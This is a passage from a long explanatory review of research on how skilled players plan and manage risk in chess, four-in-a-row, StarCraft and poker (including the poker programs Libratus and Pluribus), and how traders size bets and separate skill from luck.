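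More recent data suggest that weaker players depend more on having time to think. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues picked out two positions that players on the website Lichess had reached thousands of times. In the position where a deep search finds a better move than a shallow one, weaker players chose much better moves in slower games. Stronger players also improved, but they already played quite good moves in the fastest games. The study picked out only two positions, so it is hard to know how general this pattern is.

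Neuroscience News reported that professionals' faster moves tend to be better, even after researchers account for time pressure and the complexity of the position. People think longest when they can't see what to do, so this pattern doesn't mean that hurrying helps. Silicon Canals describes a 2026 study of 20 grandmasters, including seven world champions, in which serious time pressure made the same players more likely to blunder.

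### Estimating depth from moves in four-in-a-row

People who think aloud may leave out much of what they consider. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) used only players' moves to estimate how far ahead they planned. In the game they played, two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are simple, but the game has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions.

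Their computer model of a player starts with a quick evaluation of a position. It counts certain patterns on the board, multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and includes some random noise. It then searches:

1. It evaluates the position after each candidate move and discards the moves that look poor.
2. It takes the most promising line so far and evaluates the opponent's possible replies.
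3. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player, and revises the value of the line to match.
4. It returns to whichever line now looks best and extends that one, until the search stops.

In one example, the best-looking move has a value of 2.3 at first, but a strong reply lowers it to 0.3. Before each move, the model also leaves out some patterns at random to imitate lapses of attention.

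The researchers adjusted the model's search size, weights, noise and lapse rate until it matched one person's moves as closely as possible. They measured that person's planning depth as the length of the best line in the fitted model's search. For example, if someone regularly blocks threats that are still several moves away, a deep search will match their moves better than a shallow one.

The model correctly predicted 41% of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it, far more than chance. Its searches also correlated with how long people took over a move (0.35) and which squares they looked at (0.54). So it captures something about how people think in this game, though it fails to predict most moves.

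Thirty people then played against computer opponents over five sessions. They gained about 90 Elo points, enough to score roughly 63% against their former selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Players' pattern weights got slightly worse, which lowered their rating by about 7 points, and the remaining 15 or so points are unexplained. Estimated planning depth rose by about one step. Players also moved faster in later sessions, so longer thinking time doesn't explain the added depth.

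A second experiment makes it less clear how much depth helps by itself. Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time they planned deeper, but they didn't play better. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, and that this cancelled out the benefit of searching further.

Practice seems to bring similar gains outside the laboratory. Among 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile app who had played at least 100 games, strength and depth again rose with experience and lapses fell. The app users' pattern weights also improved, perhaps because they started out worse than the laboratory participants'.

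None of these players was world-class. The laboratory players had only about as much experience as the app users had after 100 games, so the study compares beginners with slightly more practised beginners. Its estimates of absolute depth, around four to six steps, are also doubtful, because they are higher than the players' own reports and fall if the model stops searching once further search is unlikely to change its choice. The increase in depth with practice remains under various assumptions about when the model stops searching.

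Gobet had long emphasised recognition, but in *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) agree that players search deeper as they improve at the game, which they describe as relatively simple. Recognition may partly explain the deeper search. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that better players were also better at reconstructing the patterns that matter in the game. They think that sharper perception lets a player evaluate more positions per second, and therefore search deeper.

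### Newcomers' shortcuts and the choice of when to think

People who have never played a game seem to use a method that takes much less computation. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied over 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and, without playing, judged how likely each side was to win.

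Collins and colleagues compared these judgements with several models. The best one simulates about six complete games and looks only one step ahead at each move. It accounted for 81% of the variation in people's average judgements, about as much as any model could given the noise in them. A model that looked about five steps ahead accounted for only 65%, although it examined some 500 times as many positions. People's judgements were also reasonably accurate, and matched perfect play fairly well in the games where the researchers could calculate it.

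The one step here and the five in four-in-a-row come from studies that use different models and tasks, so they don't show that practice makes people plan five times as deep. A newcomer who imagines a game through to the end also looks far ahead in one sense, but gives little thought to each move along the way.

Stronger players are also better at choosing when to think. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed over 12 million games on Lichess. For each position they asked a chess program for its best move after a one-ply search and after a 15-ply search, and then used the deep search to evaluate both. The benefit of thinking is the difference:

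benefit = value of the deep search's move − value of the shallow search's move

The study measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in the chance of winning between the move a deep search picks and the move a shallow search picks. If both searches pick the same move, the benefit is zero. If the shallow search picks a move with a 50% chance of winning and the deep search finds one with 90%, the benefit is 0.4. In ten-minute games, players spent about 6.7 seconds longer on positions with a benefit of 0.4 than on positions with none.

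The relationship was stronger among better players at every time limit, but still weak, with correlations mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 within a game. Players' ratings ranged from roughly 1000 to 2000, so we can't assume that the trend continues among grandmasters. Players also thought longer when a move's value was very uncertain, even if the deep search changed nothing, which makes sense because they can't know exactly how much thinking will help until they do it.

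Using thinking time well looks like consequentialist planning about when to think, but Russek and colleagues don't assume that players explicitly weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the time it takes. A player who has learned to slow down whenever the kings look exposed, for example, would show much the same pattern out of habit.

### Mobility and the number of available moves

Mobility, the number of legal moves available to a player, is also a rough measure of option preservation in chess. Each side starts with 20. In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, Eliot Slater (1950) found that the winners of master games tended to have more moves available than the losers.

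Having more moves to choose from helps a player because the best of them is likely to be better. If the value of each move is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of 5 moves is worth 0.83 on average, the best of 10 is worth 0.91 and the best of 40 is worth 0.98. Extra moves therefore help most when a player has few. They also help more when the player can tell which move is best, since a move picked blindly is worth 0.5 on average however many there are.

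However, winning also produces mobility. Capturing a rook takes away up to 14 of the opponent's possible moves. A player in check can only make moves that end the check, and a checkmated player has no legal moves. So even if neither player cared about keeping options open, the winner would usually finish with more legal moves.

A better test would compare evenly rated players in early positions with equal material, and see whether the one with more moves wins more often. Even that would show only that mobility is useful. To show that strong players preserve options on purpose, researchers would need to find positions where mobility conflicts with something else, such as winning a pawn, and see whether stronger players give up more to keep their mobility. Slater compared the two sides of the same game, so his result doesn't show whether the best masters value mobility more than ordinary masters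 do.

### Speed in StarCraft 2

StarCraft 2 is a video game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies, with both sides acting continuously instead of taking turns as in chess. Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013), in *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool*, analysed recorded games from 3,360 players at seven skill levels.

Players can see only part of the map in detail at once, so they spend much of the game moving the view to a new place, doing a few things there and moving on. The delay between arriving at a new place and taking the first action was one of the best predictors of skill at every level, while the importance of other measures changed from level to level.

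Thompson, McColeman and colleagues (2019) found that players become faster overall, whether or not their actions belong to rehearsed sequences, so such sequences, which resemble a chess master's memorised opening, don't seem to fully explain the speed.

Recordings of this kind show players' actions but not their thoughts, so strong StarCraft players may also plan further ahead, and quicker routine actions could leave them more attention for planning. But stopping to plan puts a player at a greater disadvantage than in chess, because the opponent can use every second of it to build or attack.

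## How strong poker players plan before and during a hand

Unlike chess players, who can see the whole board, poker players have to act without seeing their opponents' cards or knowing which cards will come next. As a result, they often lose money on good decisions and win money on bad ones.

In no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player gets two private cards and can combine them with up to five shared cards, which the dealer turns up in stages. In each of up to four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise. The pot goes to the best five-card hand at the end, or to the last player who hasn't folded. Players often measure their winnings in multiples of the big blind, a compulsory bet that one player makes at the start of each hand.

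### Whether the same players keep winning

*Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) examined a year of real-money online hold'em played by over 600,000 accounts. It ranked the 36,570 players with at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, then looked at how those who kept playing did in the next six.

When Potter van Loon and colleagues ranked players by average winnings per hand, 13.6% of the top tenth finished in the top tenth again, but 12.3% fell to the bottom tenth. Luck alone would put 10% in each. Players who bet wildly or play few hands tend to land at one extreme or the other, like the gamblers in the earlier example of 1,000 contestants. The researchers therefore divided each player's average by its standard error, which is large for such players. On this measure, 20.7% of the top tenth stayed there and only 5.4% fell to the bottom tenth. Of the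 top hundredth, 11.4% stayed there, over eleven times the 1% expected from luck.

So skill persists, but six months of results still contain a lot of luck. The correlation between players' ranks in the two periods was only 0.13. Potter van Loon and colleagues estimated that skill outweighs chance after about 1,500 hands. However, according to *Poker as a Domain of Expertise* (Palomäki, Laakasuo and colleagues, 2020), that estimate comes from comparing the best players with the worst.

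It takes far longer to tell two good players apart. Palomäki and colleagues describe a modest winner who averages 3 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 80. If a better player averages 5 with the same standard deviation, each would have to play about 870,000 hands before the better one had a 95% chance of being ahead. The busiest account in the online data played 765,000 hands in the year.

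Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, studied the 2010 World Series of Poker, a set of 57 tournaments in Las Vegas with 32,496 players. They used lists from before the event to identify 720 highly skilled players, then compared what these players and everyone else won with what they had paid to enter.

| Group | Return, all tournaments | Return without the Main Event |
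|---|---|---|
| Players on none of the lists | −15.6% | −13.8% |
| Players on at least one list | 30.5% | 9.8% |
| *BLUFF* magazine's top 250 | 36.3% | 3.2% |
| Top 250 money winners of 2009 | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Past winners of a World Series event | −14.3% | −16.3% |

A few huge prizes in the Main Event, the largest tournament, clearly affect these figures. Even with the Main Event excluded, the skilled group made money while the rest lost money. But past winners did no better than players who were on none of the lists. One victory, possibly many years earlier, is poor evidence of skill in a game with this much luck. When a skilled and an unskilled player entered the same tournament and at least one of them won a prize, the skilled player finished higher only 54.9% of the time.

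### How a computer works out a strategy in advance

A poker strategy has to include some randomness. A player who bets only with strong hands makes little money from them, because opponents learn to fold. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gains are the other's losses, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided the players take turns in any seat that has an advantage.

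Counterfactual regret minimization is the standard way to approximate an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, describe how it works:

1. The program plays against copies of itself, at first completely at random.
2. After each simulated hand, it goes back to every decision and works out how much better or worse each alternative would have done.
3. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called the action's regret.
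4. In later hands, it chooses actions with higher regret more often.

"Counterfactual" refers to the hands the program didn't play out. The program can evaluate them because it has access to the strategy of every copy. It also weights each difference by how likely the cards and the other players' choices are to lead to that decision.

*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) describes a common rule for choosing actions. The program chooses each action that has positive regret with a probability equal to that regret divided by the sum of all positive regrets, and it never chooses an action with negative regret. If the total regrets are −5 for folding, 10 for calling and 30 for raising, the program will next call a quarter of the time, raise three-quarters of the time and never fold.

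Suppose that in a small game there is $100 in the pot and one bet left to make. Ann is equally likely to have the best hand or a worthless one. Bob's hand beats only the worthless one. Ann can bet $100 or check, which means not betting. If she bets, Bob can call or fold.

At first both choose at random, so half of Ann's bets are bluffs. Calling wins Bob $200 half the time and costs him $100 the other half, an average gain of $50, so he starts calling every bet. Ann's bluffs then lose $100 each, and she stops bluffing. Now Bob faces only strong hands when he calls, so he begins to fold, and bluffing becomes profitable again.

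Their choices keep fluctuating, but the averages stabilize. Ann always bets when her hand is strong and bluffs with half of her worthless hands. A third of her bets are then bluffs, so Bob gains nothing by calling more or less often. Bob calls half the time, so Ann's bluffs break even.

In two-player games of this kind, the average strategy always approaches an equilibrium. According to *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), if neither player's average regret exceeds some small amount, neither could gain more than twice that amount by switching strategies. But some equilibria are more profitable than others. *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (2018) found that, in a simplified poker game, the method generally reaches an equilibrium that earns less than some other strategies against opponents who make mistakes.

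The calculation only compares the consequences of actions, but its output is a table of probabilities. A player who follows the table is using a learned policy and doesn't need to forecast anything.

### What professionals bring to the table

Professionals now study with solvers, programs that calculate near-equilibrium play for a situation the user enters. Card Player's *Head Games* mentions memorizing solver outputs as an ordinary part of improving.

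They have good reasons to do this work beforehand. A player can hold 1,326 different pairs of private cards, and the right way to play one pair depends on how the player would act with the others, as with Ann's strong and worthless hands. Nobody can work that out during a hand. One professional interviewed for *What differentiates professional poker players from recreational poker players?* (McCormack and Griffiths, 2012) described playing up to eight online tables at once, perhaps 200 hands an hour. That leaves about 18 seconds per hand, including opponents' turns.

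In *Elite professional online poker players*, Newall and Talberg (2023) interviewed 19 top players, seven of whom had won World Series events. Some had spent up to half their poker time studying, and many belonged to small private groups that shared what they learned. Palomäki and colleagues describe similar work on public forums, where players post hands for others to analyse, including hands they won but suspect they played badly. Players learn from the discussion whether a decision was good, which they can't learn from the result of a single hand.

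Even a simple rule that takes no lookahead, such as folding more often, can help. In an experiment that McCormack and Griffiths describe, beginners who received strategy lessons cut the share of hands they played from 67% to 37% and did better than a control group.

If professionals rely heavily on learned policies, their skill should depend on familiar conditions, and it seems to. One of Newall and Talberg's players had played only one form of poker for 16 years, and another barely knew the rules of some other forms. Newall and Talberg also suggest that Phil Hellmuth, who had by then won a record 16 in-person World Series tournaments, might well lose online to a specialist in one-on-one play. Chess players' performance similarly drops when they face unfamiliar openings.

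However, none of these studies measured how many decisions at the table come from memory. Professionals still have to recognise which situation they have studied resembles the current one, and decide when an opponent is weak enough to justify departing from the equilibrium strategy.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Two programs from the late 2010s combined preparation of this kind with planning during the hand. In 2017, Libratus beat four top professionals in one-on-one no-limit hold'em, winning about $1.8 million in chips over 120,000 hands. It searched during play only when the rest of the hand was short enough to work through to the end. Searching to the end takes too much computation with more players.

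Pluribus, a poker program that Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, played against five opponents. It first computed a "blueprint" strategy for the whole game by counterfactual regret minimization, which took eight days on one server that would have cost about $144 to rent. The blueprint was rather coarse because it treated similar situations as identical. Pluribus followed it in the first betting round and then searched for a better strategy for the hand in progress.

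Scientific American's *Humans Fold* explains that the poker program looked only a few moves ahead. Chess programs also stop after some number of moves and estimate the value of the resulting position, but this fails when players hide information. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors. If a program assumes that its opponent will play each option a third of the time, its own three options look equally good, and it may play rock every time. The opponent can then switch to paper and win every time.

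Pluribus assumed that, beyond the point where its search stopped, each player could choose among four ways of playing on. One was the blueprint, and the others were versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. A one-sided plan would do badly against at least one of these. Before acting, Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets revealed little about the one it had.

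Thirteen professionals, each with over $1 million in winnings, played 10,000 hands against the poker program Pluribus, five at a time. After a statistical adjustment to remove some of the luck, Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. The margin is uncertain, but such a result would be unlikely if Pluribus had no advantage. Facebook AI, which helped develop Pluribus, described the win rate as about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, and together they lost 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands.

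Pluribus's matches show that a program can beat leading professionals by looking a short way ahead, if it has prepared well and has a reasonable model of what comes later. Pluribus always used both the blueprint and the search, so the matches don't show how much each contributed. Pluribus also didn't adapt to individual opponents. Human professionals make much of their money by finding weak players and exploiting their mistakes, which takes a different kind of forecasting.

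### Planning and self-control among professionals

Evidence on how people think during a hand comes mainly from one experiment. In *Decision-making and thought processes among poker players*, St. Germain and Tenenbaum had 15 experts, 15 intermediate players and 15 novices think aloud through 60 simulated hands, with either 15 seconds or unlimited time to decide. Experts and intermediates both made better decisions than novices. According to Palomäki and colleagues, the experts also made more money than the intermediates and reported the most thought about things like betting patterns and what opponents would do next. This is a difference in planning between good players and better ones. But the groups were small, and the experts may have reported more thoughts partly because they had better words for them.

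Winning players also seem to reveal less. In a study of 1.75 million hands, Seth Frey and colleagues found that winners were better at combining their own cards with information from opponents' bets, which made their decisions harder to reverse-engineer. UC Davis' *Success Is Not Just How You Play Your Cards* notes that online players can't see one another's faces, so reading body language can't explain this. Players could reveal less by thinking ahead about what a bet will show, or by using habits practised away from the table.

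The elite players seemed to plan over longer periods. Fifteen of the 19 in Newall and Talberg's study described a very deliberate approach to their long-term goals. All 19 judged decisions by expected value, the average result over many repetitions, rather than by whether they won. The same standard applies to choosing a game. A player who expects to make $100 an hour at one table and $75 at another should choose the first, even after a losing night there.

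These are self-reports, though, and the study had no comparison group. Newall was a former professional whom several participants knew and trusted, which helped with recruitment but may have encouraged them to give the answers expected of good players. Three other participants described themselves as fairly short-term thinkers, and each had at some point struggled to control their gambling. One was fearless about risk, which helped his career at first but later contributed to serious losses. These cases suggest that impulsive people can reach the top, at least for a while.

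Most of the differences McCormack and Griffiths found between professional and recreational players concern self-control. The professionals said they stayed detached after losses, stopped when they were upset, avoided playing drunk and never chased losses by taking extra risks to win money back. Some recreational players did chase losses or drink while playing. But the study included only three full-time professionals and five recreational players. Two of those five had a current or past gambling problem, so the contrast may partly be between healthy and disordered gambling.

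Larger studies also suggest that self-control matters. *Tilt in Online Poker* defines "tilt", a term poker players use, as losing the ability to control one's game with rational decisions. An improbable loss or a long losing run often triggers it. In one online survey that Palomäki and colleagues cite, 88% of players said they had tilted severely at least once in the previous six months, and 24% more than ten times. Studies of millions of hands also found that players tend to take more risks when they are losing. More experienced players report coping better with losses, but this may be because players who cope badly run out of money and quit.

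A player who tilts may know the right plan and fail to follow it. If calmer players win more, that is evidence for self-control, but not much evidence about how far ahead they look. Planning can also help with self-control. One of Newall and Talberg's players, who tended to make bad bets elsewhere after losing, planned ahead by making it harder for himself to get at money for such bets.

Professionals also take care not to run out of money. They keep a reserve for play, called a bankroll, and the right size for it is calculated in much the same way as a trader's bet size. Weidner (2023) reports in *Gambling as Work* that many also play partly with investors' money, which reduces both their risk and their share of the winnings. Even so, four of the 19 elite players had lost all their poker money at least once.

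### What a tournament chip is worth

In a cash game, a chip is worth the same to everyone. In a tournament, players can't exchange chips for money, and a player who loses them all is out, so the value of a chip depends on the prizes.

Suppose three equally skilled players remain, each with a third of the chips, and the prizes are $50, $30 and $20. Each player's position is worth a third of the $100 total, or $33.33. One of them can bet all their chips in a single hand against another.

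- If she loses, she finishes third and gets $20.
- If she wins, she has two-thirds of the chips against one remaining rival. Assuming that her chance of winning equals her share of the chips, she gets $50 two times out of three and $30 otherwise, an average of $43.33.

She stands to gain $10 or lose $13.33. If *p* is her chance of winning the hand, she breaks even when

20 + (43.33 − 20) × *p* = 33.33,

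which gives *p* = 0.57. A hand that she would win 55% of the time would be a good bet in a cash game, but here she should fold it.

If first place takes the whole $100, losing leaves her with nothing and winning gives her a two-thirds chance of $100, worth $66.67. She now stands to gain as much as she stands to lose, so she needs only a 50% chance of winning.

The difference comes from the player who stays out of the hand. With three prizes, he is sure of at least second place once one of the others is eliminated, and the value of his position rises from $33.33 to $36.67 whoever wins the hand. That $3.33 gain comes from the two players in the hand. When only first place pays, he gains nothing by staying out.

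Protecting a stack is worthwhile in this example because the contest is not winner-take-all. A more skilled player could have another reason to be cautious, even if there were only one prize. Suppose she would win the tournament 40% of the time from equal stacks and 75% of the time with two-thirds of the chips. She would then need a 53% chance of winning the hand to justify risking all her chips, because losing would also prevent her from using her skill later.

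Real tournaments lie between the two prize schemes. In the typical World Series event that Levitt and Miles describe, about 90% of entrants won nothing, 200th place paid roughly $2,700, 100th place $3,000 and first place $571,000. Just before the prizes begin, players with few chips may do best playing very cautiously, while players with many chips can bet aggressively against them. Once players have secured a prize, surviving a little longer adds almost nothing to their winnings until the last few places.

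Levitt and Miles think less skilled players show this caution more than skilled ones. The skilled group was 12% more likely than the average entrant to win any prize and 19% more likely to reach the final table. That pattern fits their view that top professionals care less about finishing just inside the prizes, since an occasional victory brings far more money.

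## Bet sizing, time horizon and lasting profit in trading

Traders and poker players who find a favourable bet still have to decide how much of their money to put on it. Betting too little wastes the opportunity, while betting too much means that a run of bad luck can ruin them, even though every bet was good on average.

### The Kelly rule

In the 1950s John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out which bet size makes money grow fastest in the long run. Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money, so that a $10 bet wins or loses $10. Someone who always bets a fraction *f* of their current wealth on heads multiplies that wealth by 1 + *f* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the average growth in the logarithm of wealth per flip is

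growth = 0.6 × ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 × ln(1 − *f*).

Growth is highest where a slightly larger bet would add as much through wins as it takes away through losses:

0.6 / (1 + *f*) = 0.4 / (1 − *f*).

This gives *f* = 0.2, so the bettor should put 20% of their wealth on each flip. For an even-money bet with probability *p* of winning, the same steps give *f* = 2*p* − 1. The table shows what happens to $100 over 100 flips. The typical result assumes 60 heads and 40 tails.

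| Share of wealth bet | Average gain per flip | Long-run growth per flip | Typical result | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $450 | $720 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $750 | $5,050 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $78 | $220,000 |
| 100% | 20% | Total loss | $0 | $8.3 billion |

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, betting 40% of one's money on heads each flip has twice the average gain per flip of betting 20%. But the typical person who bets 40% slowly loses money. A win followed by a loss turns $100 into $140 and then $84, and the extra wins from the coin's bias don't quite make up for this. The average result after many flips is still enormous because a few people get unusually long runs of heads.

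So the right bet depends on what the bettor wants. A person who valued every dollar equally would bet everything on every flip, since that gives the highest average payoff, and would almost certainly end up with nothing. The Kelly rule suits someone to whom doubling their money is worth the same whether they have $100 or $1 million. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2016) notes that most people are more cautious than that. Two perfect planners could therefore treat their reserves in opposite ways, which counts against the idea that good planners protect their resources whatever their goals.

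The rule also takes very little planning to use. The best bet depends only on the bettor's current wealth, not on how many flips are left. Kelly had to think about the long run to derive the rule, but a gambler who has learned to bet a fifth of their wealth each time doesn't need to look ahead.

### Why the richest people after ten flips bet everything

Suppose 1,000 people each flip their own coin ten times, betting all their money on heads every time. With a 60% chance of heads on each flip, the chance of ten heads in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. About six people end with 1,024 times their stake, and the other roughly 994 have nothing.

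Another 1,000 people follow the Kelly rule. About six of these also get ten heads, and they end with 6.2 times their starting money. The typical Kelly bettor, with six heads, ends 22% ahead. On a list of the richest bettors, the first six or so will be people who bet everything, each with about 165 times as much as the luckiest Kelly bettors. Someone who interviewed only those six would hear advice against caution.

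After twenty flips, there is only about a 4% chance that even one of the all-in bettors has money left, so a Kelly bettor almost certainly ranks first. As in the general models of contests described earlier, a one-off ranking rewards only the highest result. In the long run, results multiply, so a single zero wipes out everything won before it. Going all in therefore makes sense for people who want to be first after ten flips, but not for those who want to be rich after a thousand.

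### Poker bankrolls

The Kelly rule also suggests roughly how large a poker player's bankroll should be. When the advantage is small, the bankroll for fastest growth is about the variance of the player's results (the square of the standard deviation) divided by the average win. The modest winner from the discussion of poker averaged 3 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 80, and so needs 80² / 3, or about 2,100 big blinds. Players often sit down with 100 big blinds, so this bankroll covers 21 buy-ins. With the same standard deviation, a player who averages 5 big blinds needs about 1,300.

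These figures assume that players change stakes as their bankroll rises and falls. If the modest winner did so but always kept only half the recommended amount, the bankroll wouldn't grow in the long run. A player who started with 2,100 big blinds and never moved to lower stakes after losing would have about a 14% chance of eventually losing it all. Starting with twice as much reduces that to about 2%.

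Tournament professionals can combine this caution with bold play. A player might spend 1% of her bankroll on entering a tournament and then risk all her chips for a better chance at first prize. The bet may look reckless, but if it fails, she loses only the entry fee. How champions bet during a tournament is therefore weak evidence of whether they preserve resources, which depends on how they manage their bankrolls.

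Still, some of the elite players Newall and Talberg interviewed had gone broke, so careful bankroll management isn't required to reach the top. A good player who goes broke keeps their skill and may find investors, so losing a bankroll is less final than losing everything on the coin.

### What people did with the coin

Haghani and Dewey gave 61 people $25 each to bet on a simulated coin for half an hour. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. Haghani and Dewey told them in bold in the instructions that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Participants could keep what they won up to a maximum of $250, but they learned the amount only when they came close to it.

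Haghani and Dewey calculated that anyone who bet a constant fraction of their money, between 10% and 20%, would have a 95% chance of reaching the maximum. Only 21% of participants reached it, and 28% went bust. The other 51% finished with an average of $75.

The average bet was a sensible 15% of the player's money, but players swung between betting far too little and far too much. Eighteen bet everything on a single flip. Some doubled their bets after losing, and 41 bet on tails at least once. Those who bet on tails most often tended to do so just after a string of heads. Players didn't improve over the half hour. Five had heard of the Kelly rule, but one of them barely doubled his stake and another only broke even.

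The stakes were low, and some participants may have gone all in for fun. But going all in was a poor choice even for someone who cared only about the average payout, because the maximum payout ruled out the huge wins that can justify it. A player who always bet everything had a 13% chance of reaching $250, since that took four heads in a row. Knowing the odds and having some training in finance evidently don't lead people to a good betting rule. The participants were not outstanding traders, so the experiment doesn't show whether bet sizing separates the very best traders from good ones.

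### How few day traders keep winning

Day traders buy and sell the same asset within a day. *The cross-section of speculator skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) used records of every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006. About 450,000 individuals day traded in an average year. Around 20% made money after costs, but most of these were just lucky.

To separate skill from luck, Barber and colleagues ranked traders on one year's results and then measured their returns in the next. The ranking used average daily return divided by its standard deviation, so a steady trader could outrank one with larger but more erratic profits. The top 500 earned 0.38% a day after costs the next year, or $380 on every $100,000 traded. Traders with poor records lost 0.29% a day. Only about the top 4,000, less than 1% of all day traders, could be relied on to make money the following year, and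 only about 1,000 if they paid the highest legal commission.

Repeated success was also more common than expected by chance. Of the people who day traded in two consecutive years, 6.6% made a profit in both, compared with the 3.9% expected if their results in the two years were unrelated.

A trader's past results were by far the best predictor of future success. Traders who concentrated on a few stocks, traded heavily or sometimes bet on falling prices also did a little better. Even so, a trader with a favourable score on every trait in the analysis had only a 31% chance of a profitable year, compared with 19% for a typical active day trader.

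The best day traders earned the most in small or volatile stocks and around companies' earnings announcements. Nearly two-thirds of their trades came from orders priced to execute at once, so their profits didn't come mainly from waiting for impatient traders to accept their prices. Barber and colleagues speculate that these traders react faster than others to changing conditions, though they can't entirely rule out inside information. If the speculation is right, the best day traders resemble strong StarCraft players more than people with a long-term plan.

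Brazilian day traders did even worse. In *Day Trading for a Living?*, Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti (2019) followed everyone who began day trading in Brazilian stock-index futures between 2013 and 2015. There were 19,646 of them (LeCompte, *Day Trading a Bust?*), and 1,551 kept going for more than 300 days (The Motley Fool, *Tempted by day trading?*, 2019). Of those 1,551, 97% lost money, only 1.1% earned more than the minimum wage, and 0.5%, about eight people, earned more than a bank teller's starting salary.

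In an earlier version of the analysis, Chague and colleagues reported that the most successful of these traders made $310 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $2,560. Over 300 days, that average would be about 2.1 standard errors above zero. If 1,551 people with no skill broke even on average, about 28 of them would have a record that good by luck alone. So even the best trader in this group may have been lucky, unless the record was much longer than 300 days.

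Persistent traders are not necessarily skilled, because overall losses may not drive the others out. LeCompte, in *What Makes Day Traders Give Up?*, describes a study of 39,744 Brazilian day traders whose decisions to quit were linked to whether their last day was profitable and how often they had won, not to their overall profit or loss. A trader with many small wins and a few disastrous losses could therefore carry on for a long time. Many more people have since started day trading. Chague and Giovannetti (2025), in *As pandemias de COVID-19 e de day trade no Brasil*, found that 968,512 people together lost 9.9 billion reais day trading futures between March 2020 and the end of 2023, before costs.

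### Luck among mutual funds

Professional fund managers have more information and better tools than day traders, but the skilled ones are just as hard to identify. Before costs, investors who try to beat the market can't all succeed, because one investor's gain relative to the market is another's loss. After costs, these investors as a group must do worse than the market.

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, asked how many US stock funds had enough skill to cover their costs between 1984 and 2006. They adjusted each fund's returns so that they matched, on average, those of a comparable portfolio that involved no stock picking. Then they simulated 10,000 histories of the industry by drawing months at random. Any fund that did well in these histories could only have done so by luck.

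Real funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year for as long as they were in the data. But in about 90% of the artificial histories, the funds at that percentile did even better. Only the top 3% of real funds did about as well as their artificial counterparts. Fama and French expected a portfolio of those top funds to perform about as well in future as cheap index funds, which track the market.

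They did find skill before expenses, both good and bad. Their estimates suggest that about one manager in six adds more than 1.25% a year. But these funds' monthly returns are typically so noisy that it would take well over two centuries of them to show reliably that a manager who adds 1.25% has any skill.

Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, showed that Fama and French's test was too weak. The test drew months at random, so a fund with a short history sometimes ended up with very few months of data. This produced extreme results by chance, which made real skill harder to detect. An earlier study by Robert Kosowski and colleagues found skill too easily. Harvey and Liu corrected the method and got a result between the two. Some managers are probably skilled, but anyone who studies how the managers of the best-performing funds think will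 mostly be studying lucky people.

### What predicts a trader's earnings

Laboratory experiments avoid much of this noise, because researchers can give all participants the same market and measure their abilities separately. Corgnet, Desantis and Porter (2018), in *What Makes a Good Trader?*, found three abilities that contribute to performance. Fluid intelligence helps traders draw statistical inferences. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or intend, helps them judge what other traders' orders reveal. Cognitive reflection, the tendency to check one's first answer, helps them avoid common biases.

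One question in the usual test of cognitive reflection is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people think of 10p, but the answer is 5p. Getting this right takes some arithmetic as well as reflection, and *Cognitive Reflection Versus Calculation in Decision Making* found that number skills accounted for the test's ability to predict good decisions. So the results may show that people who are good with numbers trade better, rather than that people who stop to think do.

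Corgnet and colleagues tested undergraduates, while Angrisani, Cipriani and Guarino (2022), in *Strategic Sophistication and Trading Profits*, compared students with professional traders and portfolio managers in London. They found that different abilities mattered in the two groups. Participants traded an asset in groups of eight over ten periods, and each person had imperfect private information about the asset's next payment. They then played a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

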